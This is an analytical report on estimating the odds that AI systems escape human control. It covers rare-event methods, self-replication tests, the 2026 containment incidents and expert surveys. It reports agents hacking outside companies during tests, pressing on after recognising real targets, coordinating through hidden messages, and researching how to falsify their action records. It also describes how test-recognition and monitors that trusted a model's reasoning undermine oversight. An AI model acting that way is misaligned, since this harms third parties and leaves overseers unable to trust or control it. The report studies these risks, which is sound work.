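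Importance sampling performed best. On the four-layer model, the error of its better version was equivalent to overestimating every probability by a factor of about 11, compared with 36 for giving every token the same best guess. These scores include a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true answers, which a developer would not have.

Wu and Hilton still thought it worth pursuing methods that use the model's internals, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to work out because the codes behave like random numbers.

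Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same tiny models. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which is the most dangerous kind of error. The older activation method overestimated the probabilities, especially for rarer tokens. Their own method uses splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of moderately rare ones. It keeps the cases that come closest to the event, generates variations on them, keeps the closest of those, and so on. If each stage keeps the top tenth, six stages reach a one-in-a-million event. The new estimates had less bias but varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an audit of catastrophic risk might reasonably prefer the activation method because it errs on the high side.

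*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies complete answers from full-sized models. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to several open models without using any tricks to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it produced its single most likely response. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. Using an altered, less safe copy of each model for importance sampling, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than simple counting requires.

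*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applied splitting to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of a severe failure. But the failures were extremely long or repetitive answers, and a mathematical formula generated the prompts, so the researchers warn against treating the results as failure rates in real use.

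Splitting needs a scale that ranks cases by how close they come to failure, such as the length of an answer. If an AI system behaves perfectly until it sees a good chance of escaping, its behaviour may provide no such scale until it is too late.

### Why escape breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but repeated tests are often far from independent. Suppose a developer reports three million clean runs, from 3,000 scenarios run 1,000 times each. If the outcome depends mainly on the scenario, this is closer to 3,000 trials than to three million, and the upper bound is 1 in 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the number of queries to predict how many failures a deployed model will produce. The paper describes this as a first approximation that doesn't cover correlated,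 adaptive or adversarial behaviour, and an escape could easily involve all three.

Tests also differ from use. Industrial software may run for years without a fault and then fail the first time someone switches on its maintenance mode, because earlier use never tested that mode. Companies keep giving AI agents new tools, longer tasks and wider permissions, so the past record always covers a somewhat different system. That record may also contain failures. Muncaster reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during government tests.

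The problem is harder if the system can recognise tests and behaves differently in them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a system never tries to escape, a 9 percent chance that it tries in one of every 1,000 runs on average, and a 1 percent chance that it would try in real use but recognises every test and behaves well. After 10,000 clean test runs, the developer can practically rule out the second possibility. The probability that the system is hiding its behaviour rises slightly, from 1 to 1.1 percent, and would stay there after ten million more clean runs.

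Making the tests more convincing would help more than adding tests. If 1 percent of the tests fool the system and it tries to escape whenever they do, 300 tests have a 95 percent chance of exposing it. If only 1 test in 10,000 fools it, the developer needs 30,000 tests for the same chance. Both figures are optimistic, because a cautious system might hold back whenever it had any doubt.

This kind of caution is the main reason an escape attempt isn't a random draw. If a system waits for a good opportunity, like the coding agent in the earlier example, its record may be clean only because none of the tests gave it one.

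Wu and Hilton suggest a way to check whether a model behaves well only in training. A tester would define a range of inputs that includes, with at least a tiny probability, anything the model might meet in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action over that range using methods that don't require finding an input that triggers one. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident. In principle, this works even if the model can recognize tests, because the range also includes inputs that look like real use. But these methods have worked only moderately well at predicting single tokens from models with at most four layers, and an escape would be a long series of actions in a changing environment.

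### The argument from inability

A developer can avoid many of these problems by arguing that the system would fail to escape even if it tried. This argument from inability doesn't require anyone to know how often the system would try, or whether it is waiting for a good moment. If escape requires several skills, the developer only has to show that the system lacks one of them.

Much of the testing has concerned self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the separate skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power without help. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, several of these skills were improving in 2025, but only in controlled and simplified environments. Models' general ability to work independently was also rising quickly. AISI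 found that they completed hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023.

Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), gave eight leading models replication tasks in a controlled environment. They succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task.

Later results weaken the argument further. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in Anthropic's simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that these small models would catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

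Model size matters because large models generally need specialised hardware, which is concentrated in places where people can switch it off. Small models could run on cheap household devices. A system spread across many of these devices would have no central off switch, although Zhou and Freeman expect that it might take days to double its number of copies. In their tests, the models that could replicate from start to finish were still too large to hide this easily.

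So developers of the strongest models can no longer rely on those models being generally unable to replicate. They may still be able to argue that a model couldn't get its own files out of a well-guarded company, or couldn't survive a determined effort to remove it. METR made this more limited kind of argument when it judged that company agents in early 2026 lacked the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust. Simplified tests don't settle whether such arguments are right, because they usually have no security team trying to stop the model. A model that anyone can download, however, doesn't have to get out of a company, because its files are already public.

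The argument from inability also has statistical problems. If a model fails a task in all ten attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is 26 percent, so it could still succeed about one time in four. A model may also fail because the tester gave it poor tools or instructions, and someone else may later find better ones. A system that recognises tests could fail deliberately. Developers can reduce that risk by training the model specifically on the task, which makes a skill harder to hide, but they can't be sure the training has brought out everything the model can do.

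Even a sound argument from inability applies only to a particular model with particular tools, and it can quickly become outdated. If Zhou and Freeman's forecast was right, a safety argument written in October 2026 and based on small models being unable to replicate would have held for less than three months.

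## What do the containment failures of 2026 say about the odds?

METR based its judgement that agents in early 2026 could not make a rogue deployment highly robust on a pilot study. Between 16 February and 16 March, it assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before acting). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the companies monitored them.

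METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents can take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). In an estimate of the probability of escape, motive affects the chance of an attempt, while means and opportunity affect the chance that it works. METR judged that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. It didn't attach a number to this judgment, so "plausibly" could mean anything from a few percent to more than half.

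The companies had some control over what the public learned. Any of them could have left the pilot without the public knowing, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. They could also remove non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. No company could veto the report, and METR stands by it. Still, these conditions make the report more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it.

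METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. That autumn it reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic shared extensive other data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers the same level of access as employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

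### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in a sandbox and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

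| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training runs start leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this. |
| 26 June – 5 July | Agents take administrator control of an internal server. After an alert on 27 June, staff trace the activity to a test but advise that it need not stop. The server fails on 4 July, and OpenAI takes it offline the next day. |
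| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI stops the tests. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack. |
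| 25 July | OpenAI ends all training and use of the research model. |

OpenAI admits that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company was still pausing some work on its models in late August. The June alert is the most worrying of the missed warnings because the monitoring worked, but staff let the test continue after finding out that it was responsible.

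METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsifications, all small.

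The counts are approximate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information.

The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until a week after it was over. The incident therefore provides almost no evidence about how hard it would have been to stop the agents mid-attack.

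### Other companies' incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which came out on 30 July, a review of 141,006 test runs turned up three incidents. In each one, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations:

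- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's infrastructure. It had considered whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was simulated.
- An internal research model broke into one company, realised that the target was real, and stopped.

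On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

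In a similar case, Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*; Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Irregular, an outside testing firm, had apparently set up the test incorrectly. The same firm had run the tests in Anthropic's first three incidents and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), had left a Meta model connected to the internet.

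Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case at the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. There was no containment failure in this case.

### Loss of control, or a badly secured test?

Some people see the Hugging Face attack as the first real loss of control. Hundreds of agents worked together for several days on something that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, partly on another company's computers. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. On 30 September, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, METR's president told the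 senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026).

Others think the agents were simply pursuing the task OpenAI gave them, within limits that OpenAI had secured badly. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, considers "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues.

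Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents, calling them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It had relied on the models' reasoning, which regularly described the internet as simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because that model continued the attack in most reruns.

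Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and pursued their tasks recklessly. It still found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did coordinate and worked on falsifying their records, so their behaviour is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

The Hugging Face attack doesn't meet the definition used for an escape from human control, because OpenAI could apparently have ended it by stopping the runs, had it known what was happening. The agents were pursuing a task, but that isn't very reassuring about the damage they could do, since an ordinary task can give a system a reason to break into computers and mislead the people checking its work.

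The 2026 failures are more reassuring about whether a containment failure would become permanent. An agent trying to pass a test has little reason to keep itself running after the test ends. But nobody knows how far the agents would have gone if staying out of reach had helped them pass. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish whether agents would be willing to take worse actions in other circumstances.

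### Turning incidents into a rate

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 1 in 47,000, but with so few incidents, the true rate could be quite different. If the expected number of incidents were 0.62, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of three or more, and if it were 8.77, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of three or fewer. These two values are the ends of a 95 percent interval, and dividing them by the number of runs gives a range from 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000.

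The same calculation gives very different answers depending on what goes into it.

| Event | Count | Exposure | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident (first search) | 3 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| Run with a break-in (first search) | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Incident (wider search) | 4 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 441 million to 1 in 47 million |

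The highest incident rate is about 2,600 times the lowest, a much bigger difference than either interval allows for, because the intervals account only for chance variation in the number of incidents. The rate from the first search is roughly the risk per cybersecurity test. The wider search includes training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of helper agents, most of which probably offered little chance of an incident.

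For OpenAI, 700 attacking agents out of "tens of thousands" would be a rate of roughly 1 to 4 percent. That is hundreds of times Anthropic's rate per run, but it comes from one series of tests in which something went badly wrong.

### What is wrong with the denominator

The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had a real opportunity to break into something. Anthropic built a simulated version of a misconfigured test whose only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. These results suggest that most of the 141,006 runs were uneventful because the models had no opportunity to break in, though Anthropic is cautious about applying them to the real world. The figure of 1 in 47,000 may mostly measure how often people left models that opportunity.

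The incidents were also far from independent. All four of Anthropic's occurred in tests built by the same contractor, so a single mistake in how the two companies worked together may explain several of them. If the first three incidents count as one event, the interval for the rate runs from 1 in 5.6 million to 1 in 25,000.

OpenAI's agents are a more extreme case. The 700 attackers worked together through a shared message board that one agent had started, so the attack is closer to one event than to 700. With a count of one, the top of the 95 percent interval for the rate is 220 times the bottom. Treating the attackers as independent would make the rate look accurate to within about 8 percent.

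On the other hand, the risk per run is probably much lower in ordinary use, where safeguards are on and most people don't ask an AI agent to hack anything. Anthropic found that the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the company's three main incidents. But ordinary use involves so many more runs that the expected number of failures could be just as high.

Some incidents may also be missing from the count. Anthropic admits it had largely relied on one layer of defence and generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and two of the organisations in the first three incidents hadn't detected anything before Anthropic contacted them. AI reviewers can make the same mistake as the model they are reviewing. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, the monitors missed the Mythos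 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding what they do, and that the recent incidents left a lot of evidence. That makes it less likely, for now, that there are many hidden cases. If systems became better at concealment, however, Carlsmith's doubt about reading too much into a decline in warnings would apply.

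Companies' choices about what to publish can distort the rate in either direction. Moody reports that OpenAI seems to have known about agents taking over an old German-language wiki many months before the public did. Clean records are also easy to overlook. METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own tests, and any industry-wide rate should include runs like those in its denominator.

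### From a containment failure to an escape

Nuclear engineers have the same problem of many small failures and very few meltdowns. The Lewis group, which criticised the Reactor Safety Study in 1978, also recommended studying accident precursors, meaning events that could have led to a meltdown if more had gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to do this in 1979.

The Three Mile Island accident had a famous precursor. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misunderstood what was happening. The reactor was running at low power, and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island while the reactor was running at nearly full power, and operators took more than two hours to close off the leak.

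Analysts in the programme take a real event and treat whatever failed as certain to fail. They use an event tree to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. The commission classes an event as a precursor if this conditional probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

Adding up the conditional probabilities and dividing by the reactor-years of operation gives an estimate of how often cores will melt. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 reactor-years produce ten precursors. Nine have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a meltdown, and one has a 1 in 100 chance. The total is 0.0109, or about one meltdown per 92,000 reactor-years. The worst precursor accounts for more than 90 percent of that, so a simple count of precursors would be a poor guide to the risk.

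For AI, the corresponding calculation is

P(escape per run) = P(containment failure per run) × q

where *q* is the probability that a containment failure becomes irreversible. At a rate of 1 in 47,000, a company that carried out a million such runs in a year would expect about 21 containment failures. If *q* is 1 in 100, the chance of at least one escape during the year is about 19 percent. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 0.2 percent.

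The incidents do very little to narrow this down. Suppose there had been ten independent containment failures in 2026 and none became irreversible. The 95 percent upper bound on *q*, the chance that a containment failure becomes irreversible, would be 26 percent. With 21 failures a year, a *q* that high would make an escape within the year almost certain. The record is therefore compatible with an annual risk close to zero and with one close to 100 percent. The 26 percent bound also assumes that future containment failures will resemble these, and METR expects agents to become much harder to remove.

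A precursor analysis of the Hugging Face attack would take as given that the agents had got out, coordinated with each other and gained control of outside computers before OpenAI knew about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents in that position have a 1 percent chance of trying to spread copies of themselves, a 10 percent chance of succeeding if they try, and a 20 percent chance of then keeping some copies out of people's reach. The conditional probability of an escape is then 0.02 percent. If the three figures are 10, 30 and 50 percent, it is 1.5 percent, which is 75 times higher. By the nuclear commission's thresholds, the attack would be a precursor in the first case and a significant precursor in the second.

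Nobody has good data for those three figures, but the incidents help estimate how quickly people notice a failure, which is an earlier branch of the event tree. In the invented example of the coding agent, the company notices 90 percent of containment failures within a day, and 2.9 percent of all failures lead to an escape. If the company noticed only 10 percent within a day, that share would rise to about 18 percent.

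Detection times in 2026 ranged from minutes to months. In one case that Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In the Hugging Face case, the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came 11 days after they had reached the internet. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three incidents. Companies have tightened their monitoring since then, so these delays may overstate how long the next incident would take to detect.

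There is much less evidence about removal. OpenAI began shutting down the agents on 20 July, but it found and stopped another version from the same model family as late as 29 July. That version was on computers OpenAI controlled. Copies on other people's computers would be harder to find, especially if they tried to hide.

Companies could learn more about removing a model by running drills in which staff try to find and shut down one instructed to keep itself running inside a closed network. Neither drills nor the 2026 incidents reveal much about how likely a model is to try to keep itself running without such instructions.

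## What numbers do experts give, and how far can they be trusted?

When analysts have no data for part of a risk model, such as the chance that an AI system tries to keep itself running, they often ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way of doing this. It can remove some errors from the experts' answers, but it can't supply knowledge they don't have.

### From a question to a probability

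The organisers first need a question that everyone will understand in the same way. Experts asked "Will AI get out of control?" could each pick a different event and period. A more precise question would be whether, before the end of 2030, an AI system will keep running for 30 days on computers whose owners are trying to remove it. People could check the answer in 2031.

Experts may need some training before they give estimates, because most people are too sure of themselves. In one experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard asked students for ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the answers to factual questions. The ranges missed the answer about 43 percent of the time, rather than the intended 2 percent. In forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored in the 2010s, less than an hour of training made forecasters roughly 10 percent more accurate.

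In a Delphi study, a method the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give their estimates and reasons anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary, and they revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity stops a famous professor from dominating the group, though people may still drift towards the median just because it is the median. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. They expected dangerous capabilities to be among the five most severe sources of harm over the next five years. This ranking helps to set priorities but doesn't give the probability that an AI system escapes human control.

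Organisers can also give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. In Roger Cooke's method, each expert gives a 90 percent range for ten or more such questions. A good expert's ranges should miss about one answer in ten. Experts whose ranges miss half the time get little or no weight, and among those who pass, experts with narrower ranges get more. The method works best when the test questions resemble the real one. An organiser could test AI experts on benchmark scores or last year's security incidents, but skill at those questions may not carry over to questions about escapes by superintelligent systems, which have no known answers.

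### Asking the same thing in two ways

Very small probabilities are especially hard to elicit. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, a probability 750,000 times lower.

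The institute changed two things at once, so it isn't clear which mattered more. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a post about the research, one reader suspected that the list of unlikely events pulled answers down. Another expected the effect to persist with few examples, because people mostly see percentages between 5 and 95 and see odds in connection with things like lotteries. A commenter also asked whether AI experts who say 2 percent might have said 1 in 50,000 if asked for odds. If so, it is a mistake to quote the 2 percent as their considered view.

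Asking for percentages can distort a survey's mean even if most people answer carefully. Suppose 95 out of 100 people think a risk is one in a million, and the other five write "5 percent" because it feels like a small number. The mean is then 0.25 percent, about 2,500 times what nearly everyone believes. The median would be right here, but it would also ignore the five if they had good reasons for their answer. Asking for both a percentage and odds, and showing people when their two answers conflict, would at least expose the problem.

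Wording also affects larger probabilities. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047, but not until 2116 for every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

Organisers can also misreport what they asked. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave a scenario of rapid AI progress a 23 percent chance. It had asked what share of its panel would choose that scenario as the best description of the world in 2030. Someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 40 percent chance that nobody will could reasonably answer the question with either 60 or 100 percent. The institute corrected its wording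 after readers objected.

### What the surveys found

The most quoted figure comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. About 15 percent of those invited took part, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the main question was how likely future progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

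AI Impacts asked a separate group of 661 respondents how likely the same outcome was to result from human inability to control advanced AI systems. This was the survey's closest question to escape. The median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for the question about AI advances in general. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, because every disaster caused by loss of control is also one caused by AI advances. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, and the means were closer, at 16.2 percent for AI advances and 19.4 percent for loss of control. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5 and 10 percent.

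The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether discussion would bring people's forecasts closer together. Over four months in 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their numbers. The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert's was 3 percent. Across both groups, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, even excluding the seven people who answered zero.

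A smaller follow-up in 2023 brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives their starting figures for a catastrophe by 2100 as 0.1 percent for the sceptics and 25 percent for the concerned group. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the medians were about 0.12 and 20 percent. The concerned group thought it important that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, and was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics expected sweeping changes to be slow. Participants thought their views could shift if an evaluator found, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Zhou and Freeman's replication tests of October 2026 partly meet that condition, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

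These results are now old, and AI has since advanced far more than many of the forecasters expected. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. When the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions that year, neither group was clearly more accurate overall, and people's accuracy was not clearly related to how worried they were about extinction.

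The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest large survey round, the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers.

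| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The slow scenario already looks out of date. Systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of new mathematical results in about a month this autumn (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), which a mere assistant wouldn't do. The second row is therefore probably the better guide to what these experts would say now. They also answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

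Even assuming rapid progress, the new panel's estimate of 10 percent is slightly below the 12 percent that AI experts gave for a similar catastrophe in the 2022 tournament. The new panel draws on a wider range of professions, so the lower figure doesn't mean experts have become less worried. The question also doesn't measure loss of control, because it could include a disaster in which AI did what its users wanted, and it excludes a takeover in which few people died.

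The difference between the rows may be more reliable than the figures in either row. The same people answered for both scenarios, so someone who overestimates every risk will do so in both, and part of that error cancels out in the comparison. But anyone who sees the two scenarios side by side can tell that the organisers expect different answers, which could exaggerate the difference.

Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports estimates from people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. The median was around 50 percent before the event and 70 percent among 89 participants afterwards. The question concerned "unimpeded" AI development, and the audience had chosen to attend, so the 70 percent figure doesn't represent the views of the public or of experts. The result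 is useful mainly for showing that one evening could raise the median by about 20 points.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares answers from 241 language models with those of the 1,321 researchers. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Their answers add very little evidence, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which include a great deal about these surveys. The answers are closer to a summary of that writing than to 241 separate opinions.

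### Late 2026: individual estimates

Several people who work on AI safety gave much higher figures in the autumn of 2026, for much shorter periods.

| Person | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None stated | Above 10% |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | "More like" 10% than 1% |
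| Paul Christiano | AI misalignment ends normal life | 1 year | None stated | Perhaps 20% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | 3 years | Development goes as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction | None given | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

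The last two come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which gives Williams's figure at second hand.

On 9 September, Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, posted an estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans. The post was a reply to a colleague who had resigned in protest. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, describes this as the risk "without proper safeguards", but the post doesn't include that condition. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, so almost all of the 10 percent comes from systems that nobody has built yet.

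Christiano's figures need more care because he has given several. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. He hopes governments will slow it down, which would lower the figure. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, attaches the coin flip to "the next year or so", which seems to be a mistake, since Christiano spoke of three years at the start of the lecture. The 20 percent figure, which Wilkins also quotes, covers a broader event than takeover, including collateral damage that stops people from living normally.

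A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He was speaking as a private citizen, and put the risk at "significantly more" than 10 percent if developers go at full speed without precautions (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Headlines shortened the first estimate to "about 10%". Taken literally, he was choosing between two orders of magnitude, and on a logarithmic scale anything above about 3 percent is closer to 10 than to 1.

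His figures are consistent with each other. A 50 percent risk over three years averages about 21 percent a year, which is "significantly more" than 10 percent. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. The 10 percent allows for some slowing down and the one in three doesn't, so dividing the first by the second doesn't give his estimate of how likely superintelligence would be to take over.

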